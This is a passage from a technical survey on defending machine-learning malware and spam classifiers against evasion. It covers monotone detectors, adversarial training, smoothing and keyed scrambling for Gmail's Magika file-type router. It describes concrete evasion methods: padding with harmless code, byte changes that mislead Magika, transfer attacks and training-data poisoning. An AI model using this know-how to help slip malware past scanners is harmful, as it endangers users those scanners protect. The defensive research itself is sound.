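In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained classifiers with guarantees against changes within a set distance, which they measured by comparing the internal structure of two PDF files. They chose a small distance to keep the false-positive rate low. A monotone classifier, by contrast, can guarantee resistance to any number of additions but not to removals.

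### A benchmark on Android apps

Researchers tested most of these defences separately, on different data. Herzog and colleagues compared several in their 2026 preprint, which also introduces a new monotone detector called MalSets. They used 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, used the first half of 2022 for tuning, and reported results for the following 30 months. Every month, they retrained each detector using the correct labels for 400 new apps, mostly ones it had classified with low confidence.

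Five attackers inserted up to 100 code fragments into each malicious app that the detector had caught. The fragments came from a collection of 33,280 pieces of harmless apps. The last column gives the average success rate against the non-monotone detectors.

| Attacker | What he knows about the detector | How he chooses fragments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Only its verdicts | At random | 62.3% |
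| Informed random | Which features it reads | At random from those that add a visible feature | 82.8% |
| AdvDroidZero | Features and scores | By a search guided by queries | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | Features and scores | At random, keeping those that lower the score | 89.5% |
| White-box | Everything | By picking the one that lowers the score most | 96.4% |

The next table compares individual detectors. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and R is the detection rate. Clean F1 is the F1 score without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 100.

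| Detector | Clean F1 | Blind random success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 68.5% | 100% |
| Drebin without negative weights | 23.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 78.7% | 100% |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 67.6% | 100% |
| LSE-Forest | 24.2 | 87.8% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |

Sec-SVM was no harder to evade than Drebin, even for the attacker who chose fragments blindly. This is compatible with Demontis and colleagues' result, because they studied attackers who make a limited number of changes, while the attacker here could use 100 fragments, each of which can add several features. But the finding suggests that limits on the weights offer little protection against someone who can easily add a lot of content.

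LSE-Forest, a tree ensemble designed to resist changes of limited size, also failed. The test may have put it at a disadvantage, because no published settings existed for Android malware and the yes-or-no features restricted the ensemble to 11 trees, each using different features.

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. For monotone detectors, the results on clean data are more informative. Removing Drebin's negative weights reduced its F1 by about 23%, and making the boosted trees monotone reduced theirs by about 37%.

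The benchmark has limitations that matter to a company choosing a defence. All the apps come from one data set, and the study is a new preprint that hasn't been independently replicated. Herzog and colleagues used existing records of how each fragment changes an app's features, instead of building and running every altered app. The F1 scores also don't show how the detectors compare at the same false-positive rate. Mail filters need a separate test because spam and Android malware contain different kinds of evidence.

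### Why MalSets loses less

Drebin adds up the contributions of all features, so enough harmless ones cancel the suspicious ones. MalSets instead processes each feature separately. A general text encoder turns the feature's name into numbers, and a small neural network reduces these to 200 values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets then keeps only the highest value that any feature in the app produces, a step called max-pooling.

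A message with two channels shows how it works, using invented values:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "invoice" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Highest value before padding | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "agenda" | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Highest value after padding | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Adding "agenda" can't reduce the first channel's 0.9, but it raises the second channel. If the model's final step gives the channels weights of +4 and −2, the score falls from 3.2 to 2.0, so max-pooling alone doesn't stop the attack. Herzog and colleagues tested a version of MalSets without a constraint on the final step, and the white-box attacker got 96.5% of detected malware past it.

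MalSets allows only non-negative weights in its final step, called a monotone head. With weights of +4 and +1, the padding raises the score from 3.8 to 4.4. The network that produces the channels needs no constraint, because additions can't lower the highest values. But when Herzog and colleagues constrained only the last layer of an ordinary neural network, the white-box attacker still succeeded every time. Constraining every layer stopped the attacker but reduced clean F1 from 37.5 to 13.1.

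If a monotone model adds up suspicious signals, a large, harmless app with many weak signals can score as high as a malicious app with one strong signal. Max-pooling also avoids this problem. When Herzog and colleagues replaced the maximum in MalSets with a sum, F1 fell from 38.4 to 36.3.

The text encoder also helps because it lets MalSets use features that never occurred in training. MalSets scored only 35.0 when restricted to the list of 10,000 features that the other detectors used. Monotone detectors particularly need detailed features. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious app that the detector can use, the detector must score the harmless app at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware with the fixed list, but only 3% when the detector could use every feature.

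The guarantee still lowers MalSets' clean F1. The version without the monotone head scored 48.1, so the constraint reduced F1 by about 20%, only slightly less than it did for Drebin. MalSets matches the random forest mainly because its underlying model is better. Two other detectors in the benchmark had higher clean scores than MalSets, the best of them 43.6, but the white-box attacker evaded both every time.

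To do this, the mail company would have to replace its linear filter with a neural network and a text encoder. Removing the negative weights from "agenda" and "minutes" is a much smaller change, and the company can test it on last month's mail to see how much accuracy it would lose before deciding.

### When attacked apps enter retraining

The attacks described so far did not affect later training. In a further test, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the altered versions replaced the originals in the monthly retraining. One version of the attacker stopped as soon as the detector accepted an app, while another continued until the detector was confident enough that it would probably not send the app to an analyst for labelling. DRMD, a neural network trained by trial and error, is the detector with the clean F1 of 43.6.

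| Detector | F1, attacker stops early | Success rate | F1, attacker avoids analysts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.0 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 5.5 | 85.8% | 3.4 | 90.0% |
| Random forest | 7.5 | 79.6% | 7.1 | 72.7% |
| LightGBM | 9.1 | 80.7% | 5.4 | 82.9% |
| DRMD | 32.3 | 26.0% | 34.1 | 20.7% |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 36.7 | 24.5% | 30.3 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 0% |

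Retraining helped some detectors a lot but did nothing for Drebin. When the attacker stopped early, the version of MalSets without the monotone head came within two points of the full version, even though he altered every malicious app. It was almost ten points better than the full version without attacks. An operator who expects only some malware to contain padding, and whose analysts see enough of it, might therefore prefer the unconstrained version with regular retraining. The monotone version is safer when the operator can't count on finding the attacked apps in time.

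MalSets' F1 was the same with and without attacks, probably because an attacker who adds only fragments that lower the score would have found none to add. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if an attacker added fragments to corrupt the training data.

### Removal and poisoning

Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or disguise features, but exclude this from their tests. A Cyrillic "e" in "urgent" hides the word from a monotone mail filter just as it does from an ordinary one, so the company still has to clean up the text before filtering it. Even then, the fraudster can replace "urgent" with "by noon today" if the filter has no weight for those words.

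Incer and colleagues also exclude poisoning, and Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to harmless apps. The nightly training job exposes the mail filter to a similar attack, because a spammer can reduce the weights of "urgent" and "invoice" by sending harmless messages that contain them. Added words still couldn't lower a fake invoice's score, but the score might already be below the threshold without them.

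## Training the classifier on attacks

A monotone filter ignores padding, but the fraudster can still reword his invoice. The company can prepare for this with adversarial training, in which it trains the filter on messages it has reworded itself. For data in tables, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found adversarial training in 18 studies, more than any other defence.

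Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum runs over every change δ in S.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes that the designer thinks an attacker can make. For a neural network, the training loop has four steps:

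1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each one, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most, usually by following the gradient for a few steps.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, keeping their correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch and search again, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Each iteration of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so a ten-iteration search makes training take roughly 11 times as long. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) cites a typical figure of 8 to 10 times and describes two faster versions. In adversarial fine-tuning, the model trains normally at first and sees attacked examples only in the last rounds. In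 adversarial retraining, which works with any learning method, the designer builds the attacked examples once, adds them to the data and trains the model again.

### The linear case

For a linear model, nobody has to search for the worst change, because a formula gives it. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and let b be minus the threshold, so −3 for the company's filter. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the filter is right. If an attacker changes feature k by δₖ, the margin changes by y · Σ wₖδₖ. Each term involves only one feature, so he can choose each δₖ separately. If he may move every feature by at most e, his best move on feature k lowers the margin by e|wₖ|, and in total

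worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − e · Σ|wₖ|.

The urgent invoice from a new domain scores 4.0, so its margin is 1.0. The absolute weights in the filter's table add up to 7.8. With e = 0.1 the worst-case margin is 1.0 − 0.78 = 0.22, and the invoice still goes to junk. With e = 0.2 it is −0.56, and the invoice gets through. To train a linear support vector machine against this attacker, the company puts the worst-case margin into the usual loss and minimises

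Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + e · Σ|wₖ|).

The filter's features are 0 or 1, so they can't change by 0.1. The company can instead give each feature its own limit eₖ and subtract Σ eₖ|wₖ| from the margin. If the fraudster can only add "agenda" and "minutes", those two features have a limit of 1 and all others have a limit of 0. The margin falls by 1.3 to −0.3, which matches the padded invoice's score of 2.7 against a threshold of 3.

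Adversarial training produces the monotone filter again if spammers can add unlimited padding. Suppose "agenda" has a weight of −0.7 and every spammer can add it. In the worst case, every spam message contains the word and scores 0.7 lower. The company could set the weight to zero and raise the threshold by 0.7 without changing the verdicts on padded spam or on legitimate mail that contains the word. Other legitimate mail would be less likely to be flagged as spam, so the filter is better without the negative weight.

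The choice of S also affects which weights are best. Compare a filter with two weights of 1.0 to one with twenty weights of 0.2. If every feature can move by 0.1, the margin falls by 0.2 in the first filter and 0.4 in the second. But if the attacker can divide a total movement of 1 among the features, he does the most damage by putting it all on a feature with the largest weight, and the margins fall by 1.0 and 0.2. Sec-SVM's evenly spread weights therefore suit a defence against an attacker who makes a few large changes. Training against the wrong kind of change can make the real attack easier.

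### Ordinary regularisation

Designers often penalise large weights for another reason, to stop a model from fitting accidents of its training data. This is regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that it already provides a kind of robustness. One version of their result concerns a support vector machine that minimises

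c · Σ|wₖ| + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

If no linear rule classifies every training example correctly, minimising this expression is the same as minimising the unpenalised loss after an adversary has moved the training examples to do the most harm. The size of a movement is the largest change to any one feature, and the sizes may total at most c across all the examples.

The whole training set shares this budget. The adversary does the most damage by using all of it on a single example that is already on the wrong side, which raises the total loss by c · Σ|wₖ|. Over 10,000 messages, a budget of c = 1 averages 0.0001 per message, and moving every message by 0.1 would take a budget of 1,000. Spammers, however, share no budget, and each can change his own message as much as he likes.

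Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic for random noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. That is reasonable for noise, but spammers do push every message that way, so a company can't assume that its regularised filter is already hardened against them.

### Classifiers without a gradient

A tree ensemble has no gradient to follow, so in step 2 of the loop the designer has to search for attacks by trial and error, or build them against a neural network and hope they also work on the trees. The designer then adds the successful attacks to the training data, refits the trees and attacks again, because the new trees may have new weaknesses. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees this way.

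Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked tree ensembles with an evolutionary search, which mixes and mutates candidate changes over many rounds. On a set of phishing addresses, the detection rate fell from 97.4% to 16.3% for XGBoost's boosted trees and from 95.9% to 48.3% for a random forest.

Searching for attacks takes longer on tree models, however. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the same query-based attack on several models trained on loan data, and it took 18 times as long on XGBoost as on a small neural network. A company that hardens tree models by training them on attacks has to repeat this slower search in every round.

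### Records with linked fields

Fraud detectors and credit models use tabular data, in which one field often determines another. For example, a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An attacker who changes the amount to 9,000 must also change the instalment to 298.93, or a simple check will reject the record. Attacks designed for images change each number separately, so most of the records they produce would fail checks like this.

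A tester can discard the invalid records after the attack, or make the attack repair each record after every step. Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on a neural network. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the model's answer. The limit on the size of changes was the same throughout.

| How the attack treats the rules | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
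| Discards invalid records at the end | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repairs the main linked fields after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Also changes only fields an attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The loan model relies heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, which leaves it highly vulnerable to attack. The payment model relies more on fields that outsiders can't change, which protects it without any hardening. This difference isn't visible in the first row, where both models look safe.

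Zeng and colleagues then tested defences under the conditions of the last row, using the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Without an attack, the loan model scored 0.308. The attack reduced this to 0.105, below the roughly 0.20 of a random ranking. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to 0.316. Clipping extreme values before classification, which needs much less computation, left the score at 0.105. But the test attack was the same type as the one used in training and ran for only ten steps, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

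Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared five designs of neural network for tables, using attacks that obey the links between fields. The results for loan requests, in percent, show how much depends on the design:

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
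| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Simonetto and colleagues' figures for STG and TabNet contradict their claim that adversarial training improved robustness in all cases. On phishing addresses, it helped all five networks, raising the weakest one's accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 56.7%. On a malware data set, all five resisted the attack without any hardening, so it is worth testing a model before hardening it.

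For phishing addresses, these figures appear to leave out false positives. The benchmark reports them as accuracies, but the clean figures after ordinary training are identical to the detection rates that Djilani and colleagues report for the same models. A company would need to know about false positives before choosing any of these networks.

Djilani and colleagues also hardened a newer kind of model, which takes a set of labelled examples as input with each new record instead of being trained on them beforehand. They replaced some of those examples with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. On loan requests, detection under attack rose from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, still well below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

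### Cheap attacks and realistic ones

Adversarial training needs many attacked examples, and realistic ones can be slow to generate. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that enforcing the rules of tabular data added little time to its attacks. But realistic attacks on programs were much slower in Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests. A gradient attack on a malware classifier's features took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that edited a real program and checked that it still ran took 45.3 seconds. Generating 1,500 examples one after another would take three seconds with the first attack and about 19 hours with the second.

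Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore asked whether training on cheap, unrealistic attacks protects against realistic ones. They tried this on three tasks:

- **Text.** The cheap attack changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms.
- **Botnet traffic**, which comes from computers that criminals control remotely. The cheap attack followed the gradient freely, and none of its examples obeyed the rules of network traffic. The realistic attack kept linked features consistent.
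- **Windows malware.** The classifier was a random forest, so the researchers built the cheap gradient attacks on a substitute neural network. The realistic attack edited program files.

The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on cheap attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
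| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on quick, unrealistic attacks worked perfectly for botnets because these attacks and the realistic one made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the two kinds of attack moved examples in very different directions, and the realistic one moved them much further. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, more won't either. A company can therefore try a small number before it spends 19 hours on realistic ones.

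The malware result shows protection only against the attack used in training. The text result is a little more encouraging because training on one synonym attack also raised accuracy against another, from 12.2% to 27.5% on film reviews. The hardened model still misclassified most of the attacked reviews.

Whether an attack is realistic depends on the task. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the letter-changing attack unrealistic because a spelling corrector removed 87.4% of its successful examples. But spammers do misspell words, so the company should train its mail filter on misspellings as well as on rewording.

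### Malware that changes every month

In an April 2026 preprint, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino tested adversarial training on a detector that adapts to new malware. The detector turns each program file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month, the researchers retrained it on malware from spring 2024 plus 500 recent labelled files, then tested it on the following month's malware.

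Two attacks were used. The white-box attacker changes every pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255, and nothing ensures that the result matches a working program. The black-box attacker sees only the detector's score and edits the program itself, rerouting some of its function calls through added code that doesn't change what the program does.

All five defence variants train on attacked versions of the recent files. They differ in the attack they use and in how they treat the older files. For the pixel-trained variants, the training attacks changed pixels by up to 8 levels. The table averages results over five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

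| Training | Success of 8-level pixel attack | Success of program attack | Clean detection rate | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel attacks on recent files only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Pixel attacks on all files, to cause errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| The same, but changing older files to shift the model's answer | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
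| Program attacks on recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Program attacks on all files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training on one attack did not reliably protect the classifier against the other, or against changes much larger than those used in training. Variants trained on 2-level changes kept a clean detection rate of 67% to 69%, and the best of them cut the success rate of 2-level attacks to 3.2%. But 8-level attacks still succeeded against them 76% to 100% of the time.

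Li and colleagues avoided one of the unfair comparisons described earlier by attacking only malware that all nine trained versions of the detector had already caught. This set held 54 to 541 programs, depending on the month and threshold. Because even the weakest version recognises these programs, the attacks could succeed more often on malware that is harder to detect.

The common set also makes the last row look better than it is. If the attack success rates on that set applied to all the malware each version detects, the undefended detector would stop about 61% of malware under the program attack. Training on attacked recent files would raise this to 66%. Training on attacked versions of all files would lower it to 30%, even though that variant has the lowest attack success rate. That variant also takes 77 times as long to train as the undefended detector.

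For a company worried about real files, the sensible choice is to attack only the recent ones. The five-point gain is modest, partly because this detector resisted the program attack fairly well from the start. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a detector that reads raw bytes.

### Image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training longest for images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this work, uses a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks as its standard test. Its best-known table uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Because designers could tune a defence to a fixed set of attacks, the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

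An ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies about 95% of unaltered photographs correctly and none under attack. A hardened model from 2019 classifies 59.5% correctly under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs is about five points lower. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under attack by training larger models on far more data, much of it synthetic. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% with further scaling, partly because some attacked photographs no longer look like the original object even to people.

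So after years of work on one narrow kind of change, the record-holder of 2024 still failed on about a quarter of the photographs.

### Defensive distillation

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so methods that need less are attractive. In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which takes only two ordinary training runs. A network computes a raw score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T is normally 1. The designer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second at the same temperature with the first network's probabilities as labels, and then runs the second at T = 1. In one test, this cut the attack success rate from 95% to under 0.5%.

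If the second network learns to give one of two classes a probability of 90% at T = 100, their raw scores must differ by 100 · ln 9, or about 220. At T = 1, the same scores give the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁵, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then also zero, although the boundary between the classes is still close by.

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked distilled classifiers by computing the gradient from the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Their attacks succeeded every time, because distillation had hidden the gradient without making the classifiers less vulnerable.

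### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives an existing classifier a mathematical guarantee of robustness that doesn't depend on which attacks a tester thought of. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed it into a practical method in 2019. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them all and returns the most common answer.

A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

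R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 · 2.33 = 0.58.

The wrapper needs no access to the model's internals, but ordinary classifiers handle noisy inputs badly, so the designer usually has to retrain on noisy examples. Because p is only an estimate, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to keep the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of length up to 0.5, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about a third of one brightness level.

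The certificate covers changes only up to a certain size, and cropping or rotating a picture usually changes it by much more. The wrapper can also certify a wrong answer. Because the certificate starts from the features, a picture of sheep that turns into a wolf when software shrinks it gets a certificate for the wolf. For financial records, *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that provable methods often scale poorly to tables with many fields of different types.

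Smoothing would not improve the company's linear filter. Symmetrical noise raises a message's score as often as it lowers it, so the majority vote always matches the original verdict. The certificate would only give the distance to the threshold, which the company can calculate directly. For the urgent invoice, that distance is about 0.28, which is the margin of 1.0 divided by 3.63, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding a single word is a change of length 1, so the certificate would not cover it. Researchers have built versions for yes-or-no features that randomly flip or delete features instead of adding noise. These can certify a message only against a limited number of changed words.

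## When the classifier is one part of a larger system

A hardened classifier can stop only the objects that reach it, and in a large security system a smaller, faster model often selects those objects.

Suppose the company buys a scanner that examines PDF attachments in detail. The scanner is too slow to run on every file, so a small classifier called a router identifies the type of each attachment. It sends PDFs to the new scanner and everything else to a general one. If the router sends a share r of malicious PDFs to the right scanner, the system detects

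r · s + (1 − r) · g

of them, where s and g are the detection rates of the specialised and the general scanner. With s = 95%, g = 40% and r = 99%, the system catches about 94%. If an attacker can mislead the router 90% of the time, r falls to 10% and the system catches about 46%, although the PDF scanner is as good as before. The router never judges whether a file is malicious, so designers can easily choose it for speed and leave it off their map of the attack surface.

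### Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail has a router of this kind, a small neural network called Magika. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and names the most likely of 113 file types (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, *Magika*, 2024). It takes about 6 milliseconds per file, and Gmail and Google Drive use it on hundreds of billions of files a week. It has made Gmail safer against ordinary malware by sending the scanners for Microsoft Office documents several million files a day that they would otherwise have missed. But Fratantonio and colleagues warned that attackers might evade it, and that making it resistant would take significant work.

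Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested that warning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (October 2025). Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Magika and some older file-type detectors then choose a specialised scanner. Google had made Magika public in February 2024, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could download the model and prepare a white-box attack on their own computer.

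Nasr and colleagues used ten files of each type. When they ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes made Magika name the wrong type 90% of the time. They then kept the format valid for seven common types, including PDFs and Office documents, and needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%. With no limit on the number of bytes, they succeeded every time. Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of the 1,536 that Magika reads.

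The 90% figure measures how many files fooled Magika, not how much malware would get past Gmail. The researchers didn't check that the malware still worked, except for the files in their test of the whole system. In that test, they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. But they had to mislead an older type detector as well as Magika, and remove the file's extension. Gmail blocks files that end in ".exe", and it appears to send files that end in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever Magika decides. Some computers have no default program for opening a file without an extension, and some recipients won't try to open one.

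The extension rule suggests a low-overhead protection for other systems with a router. A company can run several type detectors and send each file to every scanner that at least one of them selects. An additional detector can then add a scanner but never remove one, just as an added feature can't lower a monotone score, so an attacker has to mislead all the detectors. The detectors will agree on most ordinary files, so this should add few scans.

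### Making the private copy different

Google could also stop using the public weights. An attacker would then need a transfer attack, which involves training substitute models with the public code and similar files. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files for this purpose and tried several ways of making the private model differ from any model an attacker could train.

The simplest way to make a substitute was to train the same network again from a new random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. With one substitute and 10 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. But the attacker can train more substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes probably exploit something that every network learns from this kind of data, including the private one. As the number of substitutes grew,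 the attack became almost as effective as a direct one.

Changing the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers, gave a similar result. Attacks made with a single substitute transferred less well when its design differed from the target's, but an attacker who trained substitutes with a mixture of designs regained much of the lost transferability.

The private model can also read different parts of the file. Nasr and colleagues moved the three slices by up to a few hundred bytes and varied their lengths, keeping the total at 1,536 bytes. This considerably hindered an attacker with one substitute model, because changing a byte the private model doesn't read has no effect. An attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes, each using randomly chosen offsets, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who could also query the private model could narrow down the offsets and needed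 less computation.

These three changes have little effect on accuracy. The researchers next tried adversarial training, which had a larger effect. Training on changes of up to 10 bytes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. If accuracy on real mail also fell by two percentage points, the classifier would make two billion more errors in every 100 billion files. Once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, the attacker's success rate approached 100%.

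Another defence changes the public model instead. Transfer attacks work well when two models have similar gradients, because the same changes then do the most damage to both. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues therefore proposed training the public copy to have different gradients from the private one. It minimises

classification loss + λ · similarity of the two models' gradients,

where λ sets how much the similarity matters. Nasr and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The public model stayed accurate, and attacks from that model alone became less effective. The attacker can copy this step too, however. When he trained further substitutes with the same formula, he needed far fewer bytes to succeed. Google would also have needed a new private model for this defence, because it could not recall the weights it had already published.

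### Scrambling the input with a key

An attacker could imitate each of these defences closely enough with more substitutes. Nasr and colleagues therefore looked for a change with many more possible versions, and took it from AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. Their defence has three steps:

1. Divide the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into 96 blocks of 16 bytes.
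2. Apply one round of AES to each block, using a secret key.
3. Pass the scrambled bytes to a network that learned from files scrambled with the same key.

A standard round replaces each byte with another from a fixed table, rearranges the bytes within the block, mixes them in groups of four and combines them with the key, so changing one byte of the file changes four bytes of the network's input. The attacker doesn't know the key and so can't predict their new values.

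Full AES uses at least ten rounds, after which the result looks random and a network has almost nothing to learn from. Adding only a few rounds reduced accuracy significantly. With one round, the network can still find patterns, because the same key always turns the same block into the same scrambled block. For example, most PDFs start with nearly the same characters, so their first scrambled blocks also look alike. In another version of AES, each scrambled block also depends on the previous blocks. That version removes this regularity, and it reduced accuracy much more.

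To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker 512 substitutes with different keys and seeds. The attacker searched for changes that fooled all of them, and needed 50 bytes of changes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not come from the transfer attack, because enough random changes also cause errors. The researchers were testing their own defence, which is a reason for caution, although one of them, Nicholas Carlini, has defeated many published defences.

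Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses it in Gmail. It does not stop an attacker who has the private weights and the key, or one who can query the private model many times. Nasr and colleagues report that direct attacks succeed more often than transfer attacks. They also don't claim that scrambling stops attacks built on entirely unrelated models.

It is also unclear how well the method would work elsewhere. A network can recognise scrambled files because file types differ so much, but Nasr and colleagues expect that it might lose a lot of accuracy on subtler tasks. In the company's linear filter, secretly shuffling the features would not affect accuracy or stop any attacks, because it would only reorder the weights, and "agenda" would still subtract 0.7.

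Researchers had tried secret keys on image classifiers before. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes shuffling the pixels within each block of a picture. A block of n pixels has n! possible keys, or about 21 trillion for 16 pixels. That number is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can succeed without finding the right key if a change works under many keys. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports such an attack with 30 keys and concludes that the defence held. The much larger test on Magika, with 512 trained substitutes, is better evidence that a key can hinder this kind of attacker.

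### Whether a defence may depend on a secret

Security engineers distrust defences that depend on secrecy. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the principle that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hidden designs tend to leak, through former employees or reverse engineering, and the owner then has to design something new. While a design stays hidden, outsiders can't find its faults.

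Nasr and colleagues reply that ordinary security also depends on small secrets. Encryption needs a secret key, and operating systems load programs at random memory addresses so that an attacker can't predict where a program's parts are. Keyed scrambling meets the cryptographers' principle better than secret offsets do. Google has released the code, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the method. The offsets have so few plausible values that an attacker can cover them with substitutes or discover them by probing.

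The comparison with encryption has limits. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but Magika's network learned from bytes scrambled with one particular key, so a new key requires retraining. The original Magika took almost seven days to train on one graphics card. Meanwhile, the company would have to keep using the compromised model or return to its older type detectors. A thief who had only the key could train substitutes on correctly scrambled files. The private model would then differ from the substitutes mainly in its random seed, and a different seed was a weak defence even against a single substitute.

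One round of AES is also much weaker than the full cipher. An attacker who could compare files with their scrambled versions could probably work out the key, so the defence requires that nobody outside sees the scrambled bytes. Google can keep them on its servers, but a company that sells software for customers' own machines cannot, because the key has to be on those machines too.

Google's private key doesn't protect other users of Magika. According to Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), people download the public version more than a million times a month. A company that uses it unchanged to route files to scanners has the same weakness Gmail had before the repair, since attackers can download the same weights. The company could train a private version with its own key, but it would have to gather the training files itself, because Google's are proprietary.

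### A Windows detector in three stages

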